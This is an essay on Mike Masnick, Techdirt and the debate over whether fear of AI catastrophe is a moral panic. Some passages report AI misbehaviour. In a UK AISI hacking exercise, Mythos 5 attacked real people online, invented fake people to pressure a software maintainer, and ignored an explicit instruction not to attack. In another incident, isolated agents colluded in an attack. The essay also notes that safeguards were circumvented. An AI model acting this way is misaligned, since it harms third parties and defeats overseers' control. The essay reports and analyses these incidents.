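# Mike Masnick and Techdirt on AI Doom, Effective Altruism and Moral Panic

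## Who Mike Masnick is and who wrote what on Techdirt

Mike Masnick is an American writer on technology policy who founded and edits the website Techdirt. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their work, he argued on the site that warnings of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from the damage AI already does and favour a few large companies. Techdirt has also published harsher articles by a guest writer, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who describes an "AI panic" and connects it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Her articles do not necessarily reflect Masnick's views.

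### Career

Masnick started Techdirt in the late 1990s and later founded the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank. Much of his reputation comes from fights over internet law. In 2011 and 2012 Congress considered the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have let courts order search engines, payment firms and internet providers to cut off foreign sites that allegedly infringed copyright. Techdirt drew more links than any other media source in that debate, according to a Harvard study cited in a Columbia World Projects biography (2018). Masnick was also prominent in the disputes over encryption and net neutrality (the rule that network operators treat all traffic alike). He coined the term "Streisand effect" for attempts to suppress something online that only spread it further.

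His best-known longer work is *Protocols, Not Platforms*, a 2019 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. On a platform such as Facebook, one company holds the data and sets the rules for speech. Masnick proposed a return to protocols, which are shared technical standards, like the one behind email, that anyone can use to build a service. Users could then choose among competing filters and switch services without losing their contacts. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited the paper when he announced the project that became Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol. Masnick joined Bluesky's board in 2024.

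The suspicion of concentrated control in that paper runs through nearly everything he has written about AI.

### What he thinks of AI

Masnick uses AI every working day. In April 2024 he described editing with Lex, a writing tool he had trained on his own style. He wrote the articles himself, asked Lex how to improve them, and ignored the advice when it was bad. In June 2025 he built a task manager with Lovable, which turns plain-language descriptions into software. By the spring of 2026 he had rebuilt both as a single tool under his own control. He had also used a coding agent, a program that writes, runs and repairs code by itself, to make a working video-conferencing system on a Saturday he mostly spent putting up a fence. He wrote on Techdirt that the experience reminded him of the web in 1994, when anyone could copy a page's source code and play with it.

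Masnick does not let AI write for him. In *How Close Can AI Get To Writing A Techdirt Post?* (February 2026), he described testing whether it could write about a court ruling he had already covered. He gave it the ruling, ten favourite Techdirt articles, a "Masnick style guide" that several models had compiled from his work, and a long prompt. He thought the result was "decent" apart from its clichéd ending, but expected rewriting it to take as much time as he had saved. In *An Update On How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt* (18 August 2026), he recalled the same experiment as a failure that had produced "a weak facsimile" of a Techdirt article. According to that post, he now finishes a draft and then asks AI for a critical review, usually from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and increasingly from Gemma 4, a Google model that he runs on his own machine.

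In a Techdirt post on 9 June 2026, Masnick criticized employers who force staff to use language models. Within three months, people had forwarded him four emails in which a chief executive ordered all staff to use the tools or look for another job. He called the tools "powerful and important" but said they also had many problems and limits, and argued that people learn to use them well only if they choose to. He was especially scornful of companies that rank employees by how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they use, since wasting tokens is easy. He also wrote that most firms that blame AI for large layoffs are covering for earlier over-hiring, but gave no figures.

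These posts have little to do with catastrophe. Still, they exclude one explanation of his scepticism, that he thinks the technology is a sham.

Two signed posts from the summer of 2026 deal more directly with whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic had at first restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes in software. In a Techdirt post of 15 June, Masnick placed that decision somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution; people in the industry had told him the tool was useful but not magical. He was angry with the Trump administration, which had barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut everybody off. Masnick complained that the government had given the company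 no due process. He criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, almost as harshly, saying that Amodei, who had just published a plan for regulating AI, was asking for a "regulatory moat".

On 29 July he defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. He compared them to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argued that restrictions would lead to the next generation of software being built on Chinese models. Nvidia had organised an industry letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Masnick criticised Anthropic for not signing.

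But he sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had wanted contract terms that ruled out a few military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring it a risk to national security. Masnick wrote in the June post that Hegseth "can't take someone saying no to him". On 28 August his colleague Cathy Gellis reported on Techdirt that a federal court in California had found the measures against the company to be unlawful retaliation for its speech. But a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September, according to a Reuters story in Federal Times.

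### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. The usual argument about AI is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, but nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system the aims its makers intend. Whatever its aim, the system could pursue it better with more resources and could not pursue it if switched off, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine told to make paperclips that ends up converting everything in reach, including people. Other versions of the worry involve people misusing AI, for example to design a pathogen. Estimates of the odds are personal judgments,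 since there are no past cases to count. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Effective altruism became an organised movement in February 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. Outsiders knew it for careful comparisons between charities and for malaria nets. In 2016 its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI safety a priority, and its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, ranked existential risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem. These dates come from a hostile history of the movement that Weiss-Blatt wrote for Techdirt, in which she treats the charity work as bait for recruits. But the reasoning that leads from malaria nets to AI is public. It rests on longtermism, the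 view that the effect of our actions on the far future is a key moral priority. If a trillion people will live provided humanity survives, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity can promise. MacAskill was already writing in 2012 that, for someone who takes the arguments seriously, existential risk dwarfs global poverty.

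That calculation assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones and that donors can tell which projects change the odds. Both assumptions are contestable. But anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few decades has enough reason to fear it for the sake of people alive today, so an objection to longtermism does not by itself refute the worry about AI.

### The open letter and the April 2023 post

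In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. One of the questions in the letter was whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us.

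Masnick had discussed such fears on the Techdirt podcast just before they reached the front pages. His guests, the writers Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders, had come on to talk about their own series, "Silicon Valley v. Science Fiction", and both thought an AI that destroys the world was about as likely as monsters descending from the sky. Masnick told them that the worriers were at least an improvement on the years of "move fast and break things", when Silicon Valley hardly considered consequences at all. He recounts the conversation in the April post, *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong*. The post then takes up the guests' complaint that the whole discussion distracts from present harms, adds Masnick's own complaint that it serves a few big firms, and quotes several researchers who had attacked the letter.

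Masnick's language is dismissive in places ("the AI doom and gloom set"), but the phrase "moral panic" doesn't appear in the post. His criticism is also narrower than his tone suggests. He spends a few lines on whether catastrophe is likely and most of the rest on how talk of it affects policy.

### The other writers

Weiss-Blatt criticised the same open letter in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, also on Techdirt, saying it offered no clear argument and no evidence that language models endanger humanity. She wrote a book on how the press turned against technology companies, and she publishes a newsletter called "AI Panic". In December 2025 she wrote about a co-founder of the group Stop AI whose alleged threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices, and she blamed "doomer rhetoric" for his radicalisation. Weiss-Blatt (2026) reviewed a documentary in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And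 False Balance* and wrote that it "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it".

Masnick shares her impatience with predictions of doom, but some of her other positions are hard to reconcile with his. The 2023 post draws on critics who want present harms to get attention. In her review, she disputes the journalist Karen Hao's warning about one such harm, that data centres could leave people short of drinking water. She ends by calling the Chinese Communist Party's progress in AI a "real strategic threat". Four months later, Masnick mocked "oh no China" propaganda in his defence of open-weight models.

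Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, wrote from the opposite side in an article that Techdirt reprinted from his newsletter. He criticises effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and dismisses doubters as "decels" or "doomers". He names Guillaume Verdon among its leaders and the investor Marc Andreessen among the venture capitalists who have embraced it. Brock objects mainly to the idea that technological progress is inevitable. If technology follows a fixed path that people can only speed up or obstruct, he argues, then elections, regulation and public objections are mere friction, and those who claim to see the path gain a right to rule. He finds this outlook in Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which leaves the choice of which technologies get made to markets, and he calls the outlook fascist. He wants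 democratic control of technology, which he distinguishes from hostility to it. The word "fascist" is stronger than his argument supports, since plenty of people distrust regulators without wanting to abolish elections, and his point about inevitability does not need it. Brock also never asks whether AI might be dangerous, so his article does not answer Weiss-Blatt, even though he objects to her favourite word for her opponents.

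Masnick printed both articles, so he, or someone he trusts, thought each was worth readers' time. That doesn't mean he agreed with them, and he and his guest plainly differ over China. Some readers do assume he agrees with what he publishes. Under the February 2026 post, an anonymous commenter held the site's "pro-AI articles" against it because the owner had approved them. The commenter has a point, since an editor who runs the same guest on the same theme from 2023 to 2026 presumably does not find the theme absurd. But this is only evidence of Masnick's tolerance and taste, and the evidence for his opinions is in the posts he signed.

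Techdirt's regular contributors also disagree with one another, as their responses to the alarm of September 2026 show. That month Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Dave Karpf recounts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Glyn Moody wrote Techdirt's article on the calls for a slowdown, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (9 September). Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but he takes the incidents behind it seriously. In the largest, 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who thought this was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Karl Bode, another regular, took a very different view on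 his own website. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that the technology industry had talked the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", though he granted that adopting half-finished AI too hastily could well kill people on a large scale.

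## Is fear of AI catastrophe another technology panic?

The charge of panic draws on the idea of a moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed in a study of the mods and the rockers, two British youth groups of the early 1960s, as *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* recounts. Their scuffles at seaside resorts did little damage, but newspapers described them as near-riots and magistrates gave harsh sentences to make an example of offenders. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), Cohen described how the press, politicians and other guardians of public morals come to treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values. The "folk devil" is whoever gets the blame. Cohen accepted that the fights were real, and people in a moral panic may fear something real but be wrong about its size.

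In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising one:

- **Concern:** people worry much more than before about some group or behaviour, and the worry shows up in polls, news coverage or proposed laws.
- **Hostility:** they blame an identifiable group and treat it as an enemy.
- **Consensus:** a substantial part of society, though not necessarily a majority, agrees that the threat is serious.
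- **Disproportion:** the worry exceeds what a sober estimate of the danger supports.
- **Volatility:** the alarm erupts suddenly and usually dies down just as fast.

Anyone with a newspaper archive and some polls can check four of these. Disproportion is harder to check because it compares the fear with the danger, so anyone who alleges it needs some idea of how large the danger is.

### Masnick on teenagers and social media

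Masnick's usual target is Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones and social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health. Masnick's 2026 Techdirt post *Jonathan Haidt's Moral Panic Is As Old As Democracy Itself* endorsed an essay by the free-speech scholars Jacob Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff, who trace fear for the young back to the trial of Socrates. "Every generation gets its moral panic," Masnick wrote, adding that each time someone insists this one is different.

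Masnick can cite research on social media. A 2024 review by the US National Academies found some potential harms, but the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A 2026 study that followed people over time reached a similar result. Masnick also thinks false alarms harm people. Isolated teenagers lose online communities they depend on, and Russia laid the groundwork for its internet censorship with a 2012 law that was supposed to protect children.

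An earlier post, *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, borrows the researcher danah boyd's distinction between risks and harms. Calling something a harm means claiming that it caused an injury, and lawyers look for harms so they can hold someone responsible. A risk is a chance of injury, which people can learn to manage. Masnick gives the example of walking to a deli four blocks from his childhood home, across a busy street. His parents first forbade him to go alone, then taught him to cross, and eventually let him go. There was still a risk that a car would hit him, but that did not make walking to the deli a harmful activity.

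Neither post mentions AI, and the distinction does not clearly support dismissing fears of catastrophe. Extinction is a risk in boyd's sense, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet is no reason to dismiss it. Her remedy of education and enough freedom to build experience works only where people survive their mistakes.

### Science fiction and paperclips

In his April 2023 Techdirt post, Masnick did not call fear of AI a moral panic, but he made two complaints that often accompany that charge. He repeated his podcast guests' comparison with science fiction, and he said the doom scenarios seem "static". He complained that the people who offer them say nobody knows how things will go wrong, yet keep returning to Bostrom's paperclip story, which he thought had no bearing on the real world.

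In that story, which Bostrom published in 2003, the machine that turns everything into paperclips doesn't malfunction or hate anyone. He deliberately chose a silly aim to illustrate the claims that a highly intelligent machine can have any aim, and that very different aims call for the same intermediate steps, such as getting resources and avoiding shutdown.

That answers part of the complaint about static scenarios. The story illustrates an argument, as a frictionless plane does in a physics lesson, so it doesn't need new episodes. The comparison with fiction is also weak, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about three decades before they were built.

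But Masnick's remark about the real world was a better point than either. In the spring of 2023, chatbots mostly answered questions, and the people who worried about runaway AI had little evidence from real systems. His challenge was fair then, but it is much weaker now.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise in which they had to find a piece of protected data inside a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and, without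 being told to deceive anyone, invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused.

Mythos 5's written reasoning often described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They returned the model to the moment before it attacked and added facts to its notes on its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person. Then they either let it continue, without internet access and with simulated responses, or asked it about the maintainer. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. Even with sixteen, it attacked every time it was allowed to continue. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not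 to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that real people would suffer.

As in the paperclip thought experiment, a system with an assigned aim and no malice treated a person as an obstacle and looked for a way around them. This makes it hard to keep saying that the thought experiment is irrelevant to the real world.

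It is far from being evidence that AI will kill everyone, though. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty set-up led the model to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The agents did not try to break out of their isolated environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert and has found no resulting harm. Someone who thinks the alarm is overblown can reasonably call this a security failure with known remedies, such as tighter network controls and live monitoring.

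Mythos 5 also differs from Bostrom's paperclip maker in being inconsistent. It gave the right answer when questioned but did the wrong thing when working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be because its training carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. Better training might fix that. If it doesn't, the same inconsistency would be far more dangerous in a much more capable system, but we can't estimate from this incident how likely that is.

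### Weiss-Blatt's case for an "AI panic"

Weiss-Blatt explicitly calls fear of AI catastrophe a technology panic, which Masnick's April post does not. Her review *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* has "moral panic" among its subject tags. She dates the turning point to February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for the chatbot's attempt to break up his marriage. After that, she argues, news outlets competed to print the most outlandish claim, until Time magazine ran a cover that read "The End of Humanity".

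Her other main evidence is two open letters, the call for a six-month pause and one from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported the second under a headline about a "Risk of Extinction". She then describes how the alarm reached politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture, who doubted that humanity would survive the decade, proposed a global "kill switch" to the House of Lords.

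A year later, in *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, she wrote that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down". She cited regrets in Europe about the EU's AI Act and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Her best evidence is the Center for AI Safety's proposal to ban open-source models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model that looked modest by the end of 2024 and had caused no catastrophe.

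The headlines and letters show that people were concerned and that legislators listened to those who made extreme predictions, but not that the concern was out of proportion to the danger. Weiss-Blatt assumes that it was when she calls the fear an "extreme ideology" and the apocalypse hypothetical. The Llama 2 example comes closer to showing this, since the precaution would have had drawbacks and prevented no harm that anyone can identify. But people who propose a threshold are choosing where they want caution to begin, not necessarily predicting disaster just above it. Weiss-Blatt also admits that many signatories of the pause letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers, which weakens the letter as evidence of an extinction panic.

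### What past panics can prove

The charge rests on the argument that most public alarms about new technologies turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated, and that alarm about AI resembles them, so it should be given less weight even before anyone looks at the details. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear rises, peaks and fades as people get used to the technology. Its examples include the fears that record albums would make concerts redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry.

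Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten past alarms were false. Someone who knows nothing about AI except that it has caused alarm should then give this alarm a 10% chance of being true. That is low enough to ignore for a scare about comic books. But a 10% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a measure that lowered the chance to 9% would save 80 million lives on average.

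The 10% is also only a starting point. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is four times as likely if the alarm is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the chance from 10% to about 31%. People can use a history of false alarms to decide how sceptical to be at the start, but they still need to look at the evidence.

Defenders of the panic thesis have a good answer to the arithmetic, which is that the one true alarm in ten was not about extinction. No prediction of human extinction has come true, so the rate for those alarms must be far lower. And anyone who lets a tiny chance of an enormous loss override everything else will end up acting on every prediction of a large enough loss.

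Nobody could have survived to record an extinction warning that came true. Imagine a thousand civilisations, each with a technology that has a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 800 survive, and historians in all 800 will report that every past warning of extinction was false. They would report the same if the chance had been 2%. The sceptic can still reply, correctly, that a technology able to kill everyone should also cause accidents that kill only some people, and survivors can count those. This is a reason to study incidents like the one at AISI more closely than lists of old panics.

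The claim that past alarms mostly proved false is weaker than it looks. Physicians warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. They were also right, and governments phased the chemicals out before the worst happened. An alarm that people act on in time can later look like a false one. A commenter called Arianity, writing under Masnick's post on Haidt, also pointed out that people don't call an alarm a moral panic if it proves true. A list of moral panics will therefore contain only false alarms, however many other warnings were sound. Anyone defending the claim would need a list of all alarms, whether or not they proved true. False alarms might well still be the majority, particularly among fears about what new media do to the young.

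Not every new technology causes a panic. In March 2026 the writer Andrew Heisel reported in the New York Times that he had reviewed more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone during its first thirty years. He found no panic, although the telephone "offered plenty to dislike". Cashmore's *Mediaphobia*, however, lists the telephone among the great media panics and quotes the historian Michèle Martin on women who were forbidden to use it. The two accounts may both be accurate, since families can impose such a rule without it making headlines. If Heisel is right, people don't automatically panic about new technology, so when they do, their alarm may tell us something about the technology. But the argument from history depends on how many past panics were justified, and his finding only concerns how often panics occur.

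AI also differs from the older cases because some of the people giving the warnings build the technology. Most people who feared that video games would produce murderers did not make the games. AI company employees also know their systems better than a magistrate in 1964 knew the mods. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

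There are decent replies to this. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go and work on it, so opinion inside AI laboratories is unlikely to be representative. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at predicting what societies will do with it. Some insiders may also profit from making their product sound powerful. As Arianity pointed out, employees of social media companies voiced concern about their products too, and that did not persuade Masnick. The researchers' warnings can't settle the matter, but they are a reason to examine the researchers' arguments, and they should raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk somewhat.

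The comparison with Haidt fails on the last point, disproportion. Masnick can say that fear of social media is excessive because researchers have measured teenagers' health and failed to find an effect of the feared size, but nobody can run such a study for extinction. In an article that Weiss-Blatt cites, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, there is no support for confident predictions of doom or for confident claims that the fear exceeds the danger. The sceptic's best course is to argue that those who want burdensome restrictions must first produce evidence. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't depend on the history of panics.

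### The Coxon alarm

The alarm of September 2026 is a good test of the five criteria. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His post passed 100 million views within days. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in 2024, Lichtenberg reports. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

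So there was plenty of concern, and it came on suddenly. Whether it was volatile in the full sense is less clear. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable mass statements or resignations over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. In December 2024 Weiss-Blatt declared the panic past its peak, and less than two years later it was back with a much larger audience. Panics do recur, but people would also behave like this if a danger were getting closer.

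Both the companies and Coxon drew hostility. Coxon blamed the companies, which makes them the folk devils of the episode. They are rather odd ones, because Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) put "AI researcher" in scare quotes and pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction story is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* he defended Coxon against smears and noted that Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years in all.

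Consensus is the criterion the episode meets least well. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI to its intended aims, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and a colleague described Coxon's account as "broadly accurate". Outside the laboratories, plenty of commentators disagreed. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, said the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of talk after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible". The polls Lichtenberg cites show that large majorities oppose local data centres and worry about electricity prices. They are evidence of anger at the industry, which may have helped Coxon's post spread, but they don't show that the public expects AI to cause human extinction.

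Whether the response was disproportionate depends on whose estimate is right. 100 million views were a mild response if Hubinger's is right, and far too many if Marcus's is. The size of the audience doesn't show which estimate is correct. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. That would explain why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones with nearly the same content, though a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one.

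## Does talk of AI doom hide present harms and help large companies?

In his April 2023 Techdirt post, Masnick gave people worried about AI credit for at least asking what could go wrong. He then accused them of ignoring what had already gone wrong, and of favouring rules that would give a few companies control of AI. Either charge could be true without the other. For example, talk of doom could enrich OpenAI even if everybody still cared about present harms.

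### The harms Masnick had in mind

His main example was the use in criminal sentencing of "black box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. In the best-known case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison in 2013 after consulting a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The company that sold COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how it had calculated his score. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, though it required that judges be given written warnings about the score's limits.

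Masnick also quoted researchers who had attacked the open letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had warned about large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". They accused the letter's supporters of ignoring exploited workers, mass copying of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called the letter "misdirection" and wanted laws on where language models may be used. Arvind Narayanan feared that exaggerating the risks would lead companies to lock down their models, which would make real security problems harder to fix.

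Gebru and her colleagues went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because in the same response they endorsed its proposal for watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media. A commenter called Gerry the lizardperson objected to the phrase "distant future" in the headline of Masnick's post, because the people Masnick was criticising expected trouble within ten or twenty years. The commenter added that AI could do harm now and still become an existential threat soon.

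Someone who calls talk of AI doom a distraction may mean that it makes the public care less about present harms, that it takes up lawmakers' time, or that people promote it to divert attention. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

### Do people care less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the responses. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms,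 how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though only the third experiment used all three ratings.

The catastrophe headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the second, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

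The paper's title is a little too strong given the second experiment, but the results are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces other worries. They can't show more than that, because participants gave their ratings right after reading five headlines, whereas the public has had years of coverage. People can also rate two dangers as serious but write to their senator about only one.

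Warning about extinction may not even be a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached 100 million people in September 2026, so they might now state the claim about mobilisation less firmly.

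### Does it use up lawmakers' time?

Legislatures have few working days, so AI doom and present harms probably compete for their time to some extent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, calls the distraction charge "contested" and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. The British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park is an example of such an agenda, since it concentrated on extreme risks.

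*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds most of them unsupported. The paper is not a neutral source, since co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Its best example against the argument is from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophes. The paper concedes that present harms and catastrophic risks can call for different measures. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a disaster.

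Lawmakers have continued to work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. In Europe, a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

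Rules on opaque algorithms, Masnick's own example, have fared worse. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges or estimate whether someone will reoffend. The amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed those duties to December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Yet the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess large-scale risks had applied since August 2025. That looks like the order of priorities Masnick complained about.

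The stated reasons were different, though. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and businesses complained about the cost. In California, Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill to restrict automated firing and discipline at work, also objecting to the burden on employers. Pressure from business explains these setbacks better than fear of extinction does. Loomis lost his case seven years before the pause letter, when hardly any legislator had heard of AI doom, and Congress did nothing in those years to restrict such scores. In 2018 it ordered the federal prison system to adopt one. Legislatures were neglecting sentencing algorithms long before the warnings reached them, though nobody can know what they would have done since 2023 without the warnings.

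### Is the distraction deliberate?

Narayanan accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. The letter's critics offered little evidence for this claim about motives, except that some signatories had money in AI.

In September 2026, Karl Bode blamed the press more than the people worried about AI. He argued that its obsession with killer software hides a deadlier problem, which is that the American regulators who should protect the public no longer function. He complained that the coverage left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation", and he pointed to companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken organised labour. But he accepted that criminals might use AI to develop bioweapons or take down a power grid, and he thought the alarm about automated hacking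 was mostly sincere.

Bode is probably right that newspapers can sell stories about the end of the world more easily than stories about a hollowed-out agency. But he describes the fear as software gaining human-level awareness and then killing everyone. The usual argument requires only a capable system with the wrong aim, whether or not it is aware. And if American regulators really have stopped functioning, people who expect a catastrophe should be the most worried, because they are counting on somebody to stop a reckless company.

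### The Facebook comparison

Masnick bases his argument that talk of AI doom helps large companies on an analogy with Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained personal information on nearly ninety million Facebook users through an outside developer's app. When the story broke in 2018, politicians demanded that Facebook take better care of people's data. Masnick thought this rewarded Facebook for its own failure, because the company had to hold data more tightly and shut out other developers, which gave it more control than before. In his view, users should have got control over their own data, as he also proposed in *Protocols, Not Platforms*. He expected governments to make the same mistake with AI and entrust it to a small elite for fear of what the "riff raff" might build.

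There is evidence that privacy rules can favour big companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began to enforce its data protection law in 2018. Within a week the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, notably those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but the effect in advertising persisted.

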